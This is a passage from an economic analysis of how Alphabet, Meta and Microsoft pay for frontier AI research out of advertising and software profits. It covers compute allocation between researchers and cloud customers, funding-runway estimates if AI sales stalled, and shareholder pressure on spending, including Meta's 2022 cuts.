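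Meta had a similar problem with Reels, its short videos. In 2022 Reels earned less than the posts they displaced, but by late 2023 Meta estimated that they no longer reduced its advertising revenue. Google may manage the same with AI Mode, but its task looks harder. Meta can easily put advertisements between videos, while a good answer from AI Mode can leave a person with no reason to click on anything.

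Google cannot protect its search profits just by withdrawing AI Mode, because people who like conversational answers could switch to ChatGPT. The growth in Google searches so far is evidence that people are not leaving in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the most profitable searches, such as those for insurance or hotels, because Google could lose some of these while its total kept rising.

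Search profits therefore depend on the uptake of AI, but in the opposite direction from cloud profits. If people were slow to adopt AI, Google's search business would face less competition from chatbots and lose less money to its own AI answers. This supports the case for the cross-subsidy, because search profits should be safest when Google's AI products sell badly. The risk to search is that people will use AI heavily while it earns Google less than the advertisements it replaces.

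### A rough sorting of the profits

The profits of the September 2026 quarter can be divided into three parts: profit that would exist without recent AI, profit that the company's own use of AI has added, and profit that depends on customers buying AI. The boundaries are uncertain enough that only ranges make sense. All figures are in billions of dollars:

| | Profit to sort | Independent of AI | Added by own use of AI | Dependent on AI customers |
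|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 50.3 | 27–39 | 4–12 | 7–11 |
| Meta | 27.0 | 18–24 | 3–9 | close to 0 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 32–42 | not estimated | 4–14 |

Alphabet's total is the combined operating income of Google Services and Google Cloud. Meta's total is the operating income of its social networks and messaging services, before deducting the quarter's legal charge. Microsoft's total is the operating income of the whole company, because it now reports Azure in the same segment as the business versions of Office.

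For Google, the lower estimate of profit from AI customers is the past year's increase in cloud profit, and the upper estimate is all of the cloud's profit. For Microsoft, the lower estimate is the profit on its $10 billion from OpenAI, assuming the same 41% margin that the segment containing Azure earned in the previous financial year. The upper estimate applies that margin to all of Azure's revenue and is certainly too high, since many Azure customers rent ordinary computing.

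The figures for the companies' own use of AI are the most speculative. They are based on the assumptions that advertising revenue would be 5% to 15% lower without recent AI improvements and that all of the extra revenue is profit. One round of improvements like those Meta reported in 2025 would justify a figure near 5%, and several rounds could justify 15%. The estimate for Google does not subtract the revenue lost to AI Mode. Microsoft saves money by using its own cheaper models in Office and other products, but it has not published a total, so these savings are included in the independent column.

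Even on the least favourable figures, more than half of each company's profit does not depend on the uptake of AI. Meta is the most secure because it has almost no AI customers to lose. Alphabet is the least secure, and it is becoming less secure because its cloud business is growing much faster than its advertising.

Losing AI customers would reduce the cloud companies' profits by more than the last column shows, because the companies would still own or rent the equipment. If Microsoft lost its $10 billion a quarter in revenue from OpenAI and could neither cut the related costs nor find another customer, its operating income would fall by the full $10 billion, or 22%, rather than the estimated $4 billion.

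Outsiders cannot narrow these ranges much from the published accounts. Google Cloud does not separate its profit on AI from its profit on ordinary computing, and Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit. Neither Google nor Meta reports what its advertising business would earn without the latest AI, although both could estimate this by withholding the new systems from a random group of users.

Some of the advertising revenue counted as independent of AI comes from AI companies, which buy advertisements on Google, Facebook and Instagram to find customers. A start-up can spend investors' money on search advertisements, and Google will report the income as ordinary advertising revenue. That revenue would shrink if investors stopped funding AI companies, but Google and Meta do not publish the amount.

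## Do paying customers compete with researchers for chips?

Profits from advertising or software can pay for research only after a company has spent them on chips and got the chips running, which takes years. In an interview described in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), Sundar Pichai said that Google's computing supply in October 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024. Until new chips are running, a company has a roughly fixed number, which its researchers have to share with its customers and its other products.

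A chip used to train a new model for an hour cannot serve a customer during that hour. If customers are waiting, the true cost of the research is the rent they would have paid.

### What a training run costs in lost rent

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it trained in 2024, provides realistic numbers for an example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Suppose that Harbour, the imaginary company from earlier, owns 60,000 of these chips and trains a model on them for 120 days:

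60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours = 172.8 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, customers would have paid $346 million for that time. Epoch AI's lowest figures would give $130 million and its highest $1.2 billion. Harbour's accounts don't record this forgone revenue. They include the electricity and the depreciation on the chips, but Harbour would have had those expenses whoever used the machines.

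The cost of the same run depends on what else Harbour could have done with the chips:

| Demand for Harbour's chips | Value of a chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want every chip, and prices have risen by 30% | $2.60 | $449 million |
| Customers want every chip at the original price | $2.00 | $346 million |
| The chips would otherwise be idle | $0.12 | $21 million |

The last row counts only electricity, assuming that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The first row resembles 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that rental prices had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

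Strong uptake of AI makes internal research more expensive, but it also raises cloud profits, so a company like Google has the most money for research when its chips are most valuable to customers. In a slump it would have less money, but research would cost less because more chips would be spare. This supports the argument that research can run ahead of the market, because researchers could use machines the company had already bought. They would still have to wait for any chips that customers had reserved under long contracts and could still pay for.

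SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, has rented out computing power that xAI could have used for research. In 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reports. Keeping those machines for xAI would have meant giving up as much as $41 million a day.

The rent lost on a single training run understates the total lost to research, because labs use most of their research computing for experiments. Epoch AI examined OpenAI and two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs were a small share of research computing costs at all three.

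Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tentatively suggests that Google DeepMind was using computing power equal to about a million H100s for research at the end of 2025. Google could have rented that out for roughly $13.1 billion a year at $1.50 an hour per H100, about what large customers paid on three-year contracts that August. Its own cost is probably under $1 an hour, or less than $8.8 billion a year, because it makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. The lost rent would then be about 50% more than the cost of the computing, but Alphabet reports only the cost.

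### How much computing goes to research?

The best figures on how computing spending is split between research and customers are for OpenAI. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI, which relied partly on projections OpenAI had shown investors. In 2025 it spent about $16 billion on computing, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the split was roughly even.

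Research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget to half. Spending on research computing still rose by about 60%, to about $8 billion, because the whole budget more than doubled. A lab can give customers a growing share of its chips without leaving its researchers with fewer, if it can get enough new ones.

Google, Meta and Microsoft do not publish a split between research and serving. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI instead estimates how much of each company's AI computing its frontier lab used at the end of 2025, including the chips that ran the lab's models for users:

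| | Lab's share of company's AI computing | Likely range | Lab's total, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 46% | 32–67% | 1.6 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 52% | 33–81% | 1.0 million |

The ranges are wide because both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. For Google, the firmest evidence comes from Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, who said about half of its machine-learning computing served the cloud business in 2025 and slightly more than half would in 2026. Some of the cloud's half runs Gemini for business customers, so it also counts towards DeepMind's total. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of Google's computing. Epoch AI's figure of a million H100s would put that share closer to 30%.

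Google had about twice as much AI computing in operation as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's central estimate for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is slightly below OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The ranges overlap, so DeepMind may have been ahead, but Google's much larger stock of chips had not given it a clear lead over OpenAI, which rented nearly all of its computing.

### Google's researchers in the queue

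Some current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that they felt they were losing chips to paying customers. Google's search business wants the same chips, called tensor-processing units (TPUs). The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several cases like that of Andrew Dai, a researcher at DeepMind. In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, and it could not tell him. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but he concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, and he left to found a start-up called Elorian.

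Anna Goldie, another DeepMind researcher, was planning to leave when Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway, and her company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million. She says the company has obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered her. For a project of that size, investors' money was a good substitute for Google's cross-subsidy.

Founders have a reason to describe their old employer as slow and their new company as well equipped. Some of their complaints are also about losing chips to other researchers. Dai says Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 to free chips for a large training run, and that some people gave up their work. That run was also research, and a lab with no customers could have made the same choice.

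Google has also changed how it divides chips among its researchers. At Google Brain, each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of computing rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used a teammate's share while the teammate slept. DeepMind still reserves some computing power for individuals, but less is available during big training runs. Dai says researchers who want more now tend to choose short projects that might improve the next Gemini.

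Google's executives say that frontier research comes first. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Pichai said the company plans first for what DeepMind needs to develop and train frontier models, then for search, YouTube and the cloud. He added that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. In October he described the policy as "forgoing short-term revenues", EconoTimes reports, but he did not say how much revenue or how many chips were involved.

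Google has turned some business away. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it did not have enough capacity, and that Meta told its staff to use AI sparingly. Pichai said in October that a new cloud customer who wanted capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get.

The researchers and the executives can both be right. Pichai promises chips for developing frontier models, which mostly means Gemini. Dai's project was outside that priority, so it had to compete with search and cloud customers for the remaining chips. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that Google allocates computing years in advance but can change its priorities with little notice, so even the promised chips may be uncertain.

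### Selling chips to a rival

Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini, is one of the largest outside users of Google's TPUs. Anthropic said in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) that its deal for up to a million TPUs would provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. By comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

Until 2026, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud. Google then began selling complete systems for customers to install in their own data centres. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google made the first deliveries in the second quarter but still kept most TPUs for its own use or for rental. By the third quarter, Rijo reports, these sales were contributing meaningfully to Alphabet's revenue growth, and Alphabet expects much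 more of the revenue to come in 2027. Oracle, a rival cloud company, will also offer TPUs to its customers that year, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026).

Google gives up more when it sells a chip than when it rents one out, because it can give a rented chip to a researcher once the contract ends.

SemiAnalysis made the harshest case against these deals in August 2026, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026). It estimates that Google is selling more than 20% of its TPU shipments from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on top of the TPUs that Anthropic rents. It puts the backlog of TPU systems at more than $150 billion. At the price it uses, about $35 billion per gigawatt, that is over four gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

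Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would replace Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind and that several of its best-known researchers were leaving. Two days later, Kan and colleagues concluded that Google's cloud division had won a long fight over computing power, and that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of becoming one again.

Kan and colleagues' figures show how much computing power Google is selling, but not that the sales caused Gemini's troubles. They also blame bureaucracy, timid strategy and the loss of talented staff. Gemini's troubles may also partly explain the sales. They report that growth in developers' use of Gemini slowed from 60% in the first quarter of 2026 to 38% in the second. If fewer customers than expected want Gemini, it makes sense for Google to rent chips to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues made their forecast before Google released Gemini 4.

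Ashkenazi expected the cloud's share of Google's computing to rise only slightly in 2026, which is some further evidence against researchers suddenly losing out to paying customers. But that share covers only the chips Google operates, so it leaves out the systems Google sells.

### Do outside sales pay for more chips?

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, calls it "overly simplistic" to think that every chip for a customer is a chip taken from a researcher (Stratechery, *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, April 2026). He argues that larger orders get Google better terms from its suppliers, which makes each TPU cheaper, and that income from customers helps to fund research. Customers who install TPUs in their own buildings also bring in cash without Google having to build a data centre for them.

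Google's profit on TPU systems could pay for a lot of chips. Kan and colleagues put the operating margin on these systems in the low-30% range. At 32%, a system that sells for $100 costs Google $68 and earns it $32. Before tax, the profit from two sales would almost cover the cost of a third system for DeepMind.

This works only if Google's suppliers can make the third system. Kurian says the TPUs in outside data centres come from the same global allocation as the rest, and that there is never enough computing power. So in 2026, a system for Anthropic probably meant one fewer for somebody else. His argument is stronger over several years, because large, dependable orders give suppliers a reason to expand.

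Kurian also says that outside customers fill quiet hours. People ask chatbots most of their questions during the day, so Google can rent out chips that would otherwise sit idle at night. But researchers can use those hours too, as the Google Brain staff did when they borrowed credits from sleeping colleagues. If researchers have work ready to run, renting out the chips reduces the research Google can do.

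Kurian, Pichai and other executives decide the allocation in regular meetings. Kurian says they aim to balance selling Gemini, building it into other products and renting out computing power. His team both runs the cloud business and supplies the infrastructure for all of Alphabet.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft faces the same choice, though less of its own research is at stake so far. Herrera reports that it has struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models while demand for its cloud still exceeds supply. In the Kurian interview, Stratechery's interviewer recalled Microsoft saying that it had given Azure less capacity because of its internal workloads. Those workloads include products such as Copilot as well as research, so Azure customers sometimes lose capacity to customers of Microsoft's other products.

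Microsoft gave up little rental income to train its early models. At $2 an hour each, the 15,000 H100s it used for MAI-1-preview would have earned $720,000 a day. Even a 90-day run would have cost $65 million in lost rent, about 0.2% of Azure's revenue in the September 2026 quarter. The conflict will grow if Microsoft tries to match OpenAI's largest models while OpenAI is also asking for more of Microsoft's chips.

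Meta had almost no outside customers for its computing power at the end of 2025, so its lab competed for chips mainly with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI, Meta said early that year that most of its 2025 capital expenditure would go to its core business. When Meta takes a chip from those systems for research, it loses advertising revenue rather than rent from a cloud customer. The lost revenue is harder to estimate, because nobody outside Meta knows how much one more chip improves its advertisements. Since September 2026, users of Meta's Muse agent have also been competing with the researchers for chips.

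Meta is also starting to face a choice between using its chips for research and renting them out. Kan and colleagues describe Meta and SpaceX as renting out spare capacity at good prices while keeping the right to take it back for their researchers. Meta's income from this was still small in the third quarter of 2026. On those terms, Meta could rent out chips while demand is strong and take them back when its lab needs them, which Google cannot do with the systems it has sold.

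## How long could the companies fund frontier research if AI sales stalled?

Suppose AI customers keep spending what they spend now but no more, and the managers of Google, Meta and Microsoft still want the best model. How long the companies could fund the research would depend partly on profits from their older businesses, but much more on how fast research costs grow.

Let S be the cash that a company could spend on research this year, and R the yearly cost of its research. S grows by a factor h each year and R by a factor g. The research absorbs all the cash after t years, when

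S × hᵗ = R × gᵗ

Dividing both sides by R × hᵗ gives S/R = (g/h)ᵗ, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S/R) / ln(g/h)

This time is the company's runway. If g is no larger than h, research costs never catch up with the cash and the runway never ends.

A hypothetical company has $120 billion of cash, growing by 10% a year, and research costs of $30 billion. If research costs multiply by 2.5 each year, they reach $75 billion after one year, when cash is $132 billion, and $188 billion after two, when cash is $145 billion. By the formula, costs overtake cash after 1.7 years. If costs multiply by only 1.5 each year, they overtake cash after 4.5 years.

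The runway in years for the same company, at other growth rates:

| Research costs grow by | Cash does not grow | Cash grows 10% a year | Cash grows 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 times a year | 3.4 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Extra cash helps little when research costs grow fast. At the middle rate, the company would last 1.7 years with $120 billion and 2.5 years with $240 billion, so doubling its cash adds about ten months.

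### How fast do research costs grow?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training a frontier model is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The computing used in training has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the performance each dollar of chips buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.5 gives cost growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to the estimate.

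*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth over a longer period. It estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9.

Both estimates are for training runs, which are a small part of a lab's research computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that total computing spending has also been growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, which would stop growing if AI sales stalled.

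According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend a total of $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend roughly $25 billion on computing for research alone. That is five times the $5 billion it spent in 2024, or growth of 2.2 times a year.

Total pay for researchers probably grows more slowly than spending on computing. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts annual staff growth at 1.4 times at DeepMind, 2 times at OpenAI and 2.4 times at Anthropic. The slower growth in pay slows the growth of total costs at first, but the effect fades as computing becomes a larger share of them.

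Spending could also plausibly grow more slowly, at 1.7 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, according to *Trends in AI*. After allowing for better chips, a lab would have to multiply its spending by about 1.7 each year to keep a constant share of that computing power. The Alphabet-level line in Alphabet's accounts, which is largely model development, grew at the same rate in the year to September 2026.

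Spending cannot keep growing at the highest rate for long. Google's research costs $64 billion a year, based on the earlier cash estimate of $16 billion a quarter. If that grew 3.5-fold each year, it would reach $784 billion in two years, about what analysts expect the whole industry to spend on technology infrastructure in 2026.

### The runway of each company

Operating cash flow is a reasonable figure for S, but it needs two corrections. Companies have already deducted researchers' pay from it, and they will need some of it to replace old equipment. At Alphabet the two corrections nearly cancel out. Adding back about $24 billion of research running costs and subtracting $33 billion for replacing equipment (a year's depreciation at the latest rate) would shorten the runway by less than a month if research costs grew 2.4-fold each year.

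Alphabet's operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the year to September 2026, and Microsoft's was $183 billion in the year to June. Meta's ran at an annual rate of $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If AI sales stalled, 10% a year seems a fair estimate of how fast these cash flows would grow. Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of these three companies plus Amazon and Oracle was growing about 23% a year, but some of that growth came from rising sales to AI customers. Meta, which has almost no such sales, increased its operating cash flow by 9% in the year to the third quarter.

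The cost of research is harder to estimate:

- For Alphabet, the lower figure is $31 billion a year, the cost of the Alphabet-level line at its latest quarterly rate. The higher one is $82 billion, which counts equipment at its purchase price and assumes that researchers use 30% of it.
- For Meta, the range is $25 billion to $60 billion. It assumes that the lab gets between 33% and 81% of the $140 billion of capital expenditure expected for 2026, that half of the lab's share goes to research, and that pay adds a few billion dollars.
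- Microsoft spends much less on its own general models, but in a long stall it might have to replace OpenAI's research. Half of OpenAI's planned computing bill for 2026 is $25 billion, and matching the higher estimate for Google would take about $80 billion.

With cash growing 10% a year, the formula gives these runways, in years. The shorter time in each range goes with the higher research cost:

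| | Cash, $ billion | Research cost, $ billion | Costs grow 3.5 times | Costs grow 2.4 times | Costs grow 1.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 180 | 31–82 | 0.7–1.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 1.8–4.0 |
| Meta | 129 | 25–60 | 0.7–1.4 | 1.0–2.1 | 1.8–3.8 |
| Microsoft | 183 | 25–80 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.1–2.6 | 1.9–4.6 |

The three companies' runways look similar, and they vary more with the assumed growth rate than from company to company. Profit from AI customers also affects them less than one might expect. If Alphabet lost all of Google Cloud's operating income, about $44 billion a year at the latest rate, its runway would shorten by only four or five months at the middle growth rate.

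Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and traded securities in September. If it could sell all the securities at their September value, the reserve would cover the shortfall for about 16 months after the crossing, again at the middle rate.

A similar calculation by Epoch AI shows the risk of extrapolating growth rates. Epoch compared operating cash flow with all capital expenditure, which was growing about 70% a year at the five companies. Using data up to March 2026, it projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow at Alphabet around the first quarter of 2027, at Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and at Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, a year earlier than projected.

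One or two bad quarters are too few to show a trend, and Meta's figure also includes lease repayments, which Epoch AI leaves out. But the companies' plans had changed too. Wall Street's forecast of AI capital expenditure for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026).

### Spare machines, cheaper chips and better methods

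If AI sales stalled, researchers could use some of the machines a company had bought for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google was operating roughly 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used about a million of them for research. If a stall left another million idle, Google could double its research computing without buying more chips. At the middle growth rate, and with chips improving as they have been, that would cover six or seven months of growth in research computing.

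The companies would continue to add spare machines after the stall began. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, so a company would still be opening centres planned for demand that had not appeared. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion. A company that had already spent most of that sum would have good reason to finish the centre and let its researchers use it.

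Research can also advance on a fixed budget. If a company spends the same amount on chips every year and chips keep improving at the recent rate, the chips it buys in the fourth year will provide 3.3 times as much computing as those it bought in the first. If none wear out, all four years' chips together will provide eight times as much as the first year's alone. A slump might make chips even cheaper.

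Better training methods and data also cut the cost of developing a model of given ability by about two-thirds each year, according to a review of 2025 by Epoch AI. With better chips as well, a fixed training budget would buy about 4.5 times as much effective training each year as the year before. If the computing used for training kept growing at its recent rate, effective training would grow 15-fold a year.

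A lab on a fixed budget would therefore keep improving its models, but would fall behind any rival that could still afford the old pace. Its methods might also improve more slowly than before, because researchers find better methods by running experiments and would have fewer new chips to run them on.

### Bills that fall due anyway

The runways above assume that a company can immediately stop building for customers and spend the money on research, but contracts make that impossible. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for equipment, power or buildings that a supplier has not yet delivered. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, on the finance site Second Order, notes that these commitments stay off the balance sheet until delivery, so they don't appear among a company's debts, and that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count them differently.

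Rijo puts Alphabet's commitments, including future leases, at $1.08 trillion, but when the payments are due matters more than the total. At the end of June, when Alphabet's purchase commitments were $811 billion, about $200.7 billion was due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website. If operating cash flow grew by 10%, it would be about $197 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due. If the other $610 billion were spread evenly from then to the end of 2031, Alphabet would owe about $136 billion a year.

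The comparison makes Alphabet look more constrained than it is, partly because some of these bills are already subtracted from operating cash flow. The commitments also include inventory that Alphabet may sell to customers and chips that its researchers could use. If AI sales stalled, Alphabet would have much less choice about what to buy, but its lab would not necessarily run short of machines. The lab could still lack cash for staff or for a newer kind of chip.

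A stall would increase some costs. By September, Alphabet had guaranteed $48.0 billion of other companies' data centre rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised another $27.7 billion (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Alphabet would have to cover the rent if those tenants defaulted, which is most likely when they cannot sell AI.

Microsoft's lease payments due in the year from June 2026 total $32.4 billion, 18% of its latest annual operating cash flow. That leaves most of that cash flow for other uses, although Microsoft also has to pay for equipment it has ordered.

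Depreciation on idle data centres would reduce profit as well. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Rijo reports, and its purchases that quarter were six times its depreciation. If depreciation doubled while revenue and other costs stayed the same, operating income would fall by about a fifth. The formula leaves this out because it counts only cash, but managers would have to explain the lower profit to shareholders.

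### Courts and the advertising profits

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, as long as the arrangement is not exclusive. An appeal is before the federal appeals court in Washington.

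Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in the appeal and want Google broken up, argue that its search monopoly supplied the cash, computing power and data for its AI work. The history supports their claim about the cash, since Google was paying for neural-network research years before it could sell a chatbot. But it doesn't show how much of that money came from breaking the law, because a popular search engine would have earned Google large profits even in a competitive market.

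A ban on the Apple payments might change Google's runway very little. Saving $20 billion a year would add about seven weeks at the middle growth rate if Google lost no searches. It would probably lose some, because it is unlikely to pay that much for a position that brings it nothing. A break-up that separated search from DeepMind would be far more serious, because DeepMind would lose its subsidy from search and need its own customers or investors.

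A stall in AI could make tougher remedies against Google more likely. Mehta was lenient partly because he expected AI companies such as OpenAI to compete with Google's search engine. If people stopped adopting chatbots, that argument would be weaker, and Google could face a greater legal threat to its search profits when it most needed them for research.

Meta faces claims for money rather than a break-up. Its settlement over young people's mental health costs about $1.8 billion a year for ten years, which would shorten its runway by about a week at the middle growth rate.

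Even if Meta had to pay New Mexico's $25 billion Cambridge Analytica penalty every year, which nobody has proposed, its runway would shorten by only about three months. Gerut reports that a jury found more than 43 million violations, which would have allowed a much larger penalty of nearly $220 billion. That is about 20 months of Meta's operating cash flow, enough to stop the company from funding frontier research out of its own income for well over a year.

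### The pace that rivals set

Advertising and software profits could therefore fund frontier research at its recent rate of growth for between eight months and four and a half years, or about a year longer for a company with large savings. That is long enough to train several generations of models without any growth in AI sales. The companies would still depend on the market eventually, because no established business grows as fast as spending on frontier research has.

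But a company that wants the best model only has to stay ahead of its rivals. If AI sales stalled, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble doubling or tripling their research spending each year, because they depend on customers and on investors who expect more customers. Google could then let its research costs grow by 10% a year, the same rate as its cash, and keep the lead for as long as its advertising business lasted. In the formula, g would equal h, and the runway would be unlimited.

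Google, Meta and Microsoft also compete with one another, and all three would still have the profits from their older businesses. If each tried to outspend the others, research costs could keep growing fast even after the stand-alone labs had fallen back, and the runways in the table would apply again. If all three slowed the growth of their spending, they could fund research indefinitely, but their models would improve more slowly than they do now unless better methods made up for the slower growth in computing.

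## Can shareholders and lenders stop the spending?

The runways above assume that managers keep funding research for as long as the cash lasts. But other people own most of each company, lend it money and work for it, and they have several ways to put pressure on managers:

- Shareholders can vote. They elect the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive.
- Shareholders can sell their shares, which lowers the price.
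- Investors can refuse to buy new shares, or pay less for them.
- Lenders can charge more interest or refuse to lend.
- Staff who take much of their pay in shares can leave if the price falls.

A low share price matters most to a company that issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. If the share price of Harbour, the imaginary company, falls from $100 to $80, its bank balance doesn't change and its chips keep running. But to raise $10 billion, it now has to sell 125 million new shares instead of 100 million, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. To give an engineer $200,000 a year in shares, it has to hand over 2,500 instead of 2,000.

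### Who has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns a small part of Meta's shares but controls most of its votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each and the publicly traded Class A shares carry one. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a similar arrangement.

| | Largest holders | Share of votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.6% | 13.4% |
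| Alphabet | Page and Brin together, 2025 | just over half | about 12% |
| Microsoft | no controlling holder | | |

Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board even if every other shareholder votes against him, and he would still win by 21 percentage points. Page and Brin have to vote together to outvote Alphabet's other shareholders, and neither runs the company day to day.

Every Microsoft share carries one vote, and the largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. A small investor can therefore achieve more there than at Google or Meta. In 2013 ValueAct, an investment firm that owned less than 1% of Microsoft, pressed the company to change. A week after chief executive Steve Ballmer announced his retirement, Microsoft agreed to offer ValueAct's president a board seat.

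Shareholders almost never vote on how much a company spends. American rules let companies leave shareholders' proposals about ordinary business, which usually includes the budget, off the ballot. Most proposals that do reach a vote are only advisory. The 2024 proposals on AI asked for reports on risks. Those on misinformation won less than a fifth of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, and one on the data Microsoft uses for AI won more than a third.

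At Meta, shareholders have put more effort into changing the voting system. For the annual meeting in May 2026, NorthStar Asset Management (2026) proposed giving every share one vote. Another proposal asked Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of share, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of investors. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* cites supporters' figure that 84% of outside shareholders backed one vote per share in 2024. The 2024 proposal failed because Zuckerberg opposed it.

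### The 2022 revolt at Meta

Shareholders once got Zuckerberg to cut spending, even though they could not outvote him. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Its Reality Labs division lost $10.2 billion that year and $13.7 billion in 2022. Apple had also made it harder for Facebook to track iPhone users, TikTok was drawing away younger people, and Meta's revenue had begun to shrink.

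On October 24, 2022, Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter called *Time to Get Fit*. Altimeter owned only about 0.1% of Meta. Gerstner wrote that Meta had too many people and too many ideas, and that investors had lost confidence in it. He asked for three cuts, which he thought would double free cash flow to $40 billion a year.

Two days later, Meta reported that revenue had fallen 4% and that free cash flow for the quarter was only $173 million. It forecast capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 and much larger losses at Reality Labs. Zuckerberg asked investors to be patient. The shares fell almost 25% the next day, and in early November they traded below $90, less than a quarter of their peak of about $380 in September 2021.

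Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts on November 9 and took the blame for having hired too many people during the pandemic. In February 2023 he declared a "year of efficiency", and in March he announced another 10,000 cuts. Meta also redesigned its data centres and reduced its forecast for capital expenditure several times. The results for 2023 can be set against Gerstner's requests:

| Altimeter's request | What Meta did |
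|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Had 23% fewer employees at the end of 2023 than in September 2022 |
| Cut capital expenditure from $30 billion to $25 billion a year | Spent $28.1 billion in 2023, down from $32.0 billion in 2022 |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on Reality Labs | Lost $16.1 billion on it in 2023, up from $13.7 billion in 2022 |

Meta's free cash flow reached $43 billion in 2023, and its share price nearly tripled. Losses at Reality Labs kept growing, to $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg gave way to investors on staff and data centres, but not on Reality Labs, the project they disliked most. He is reducing its losses only now that he wants the money for AI.

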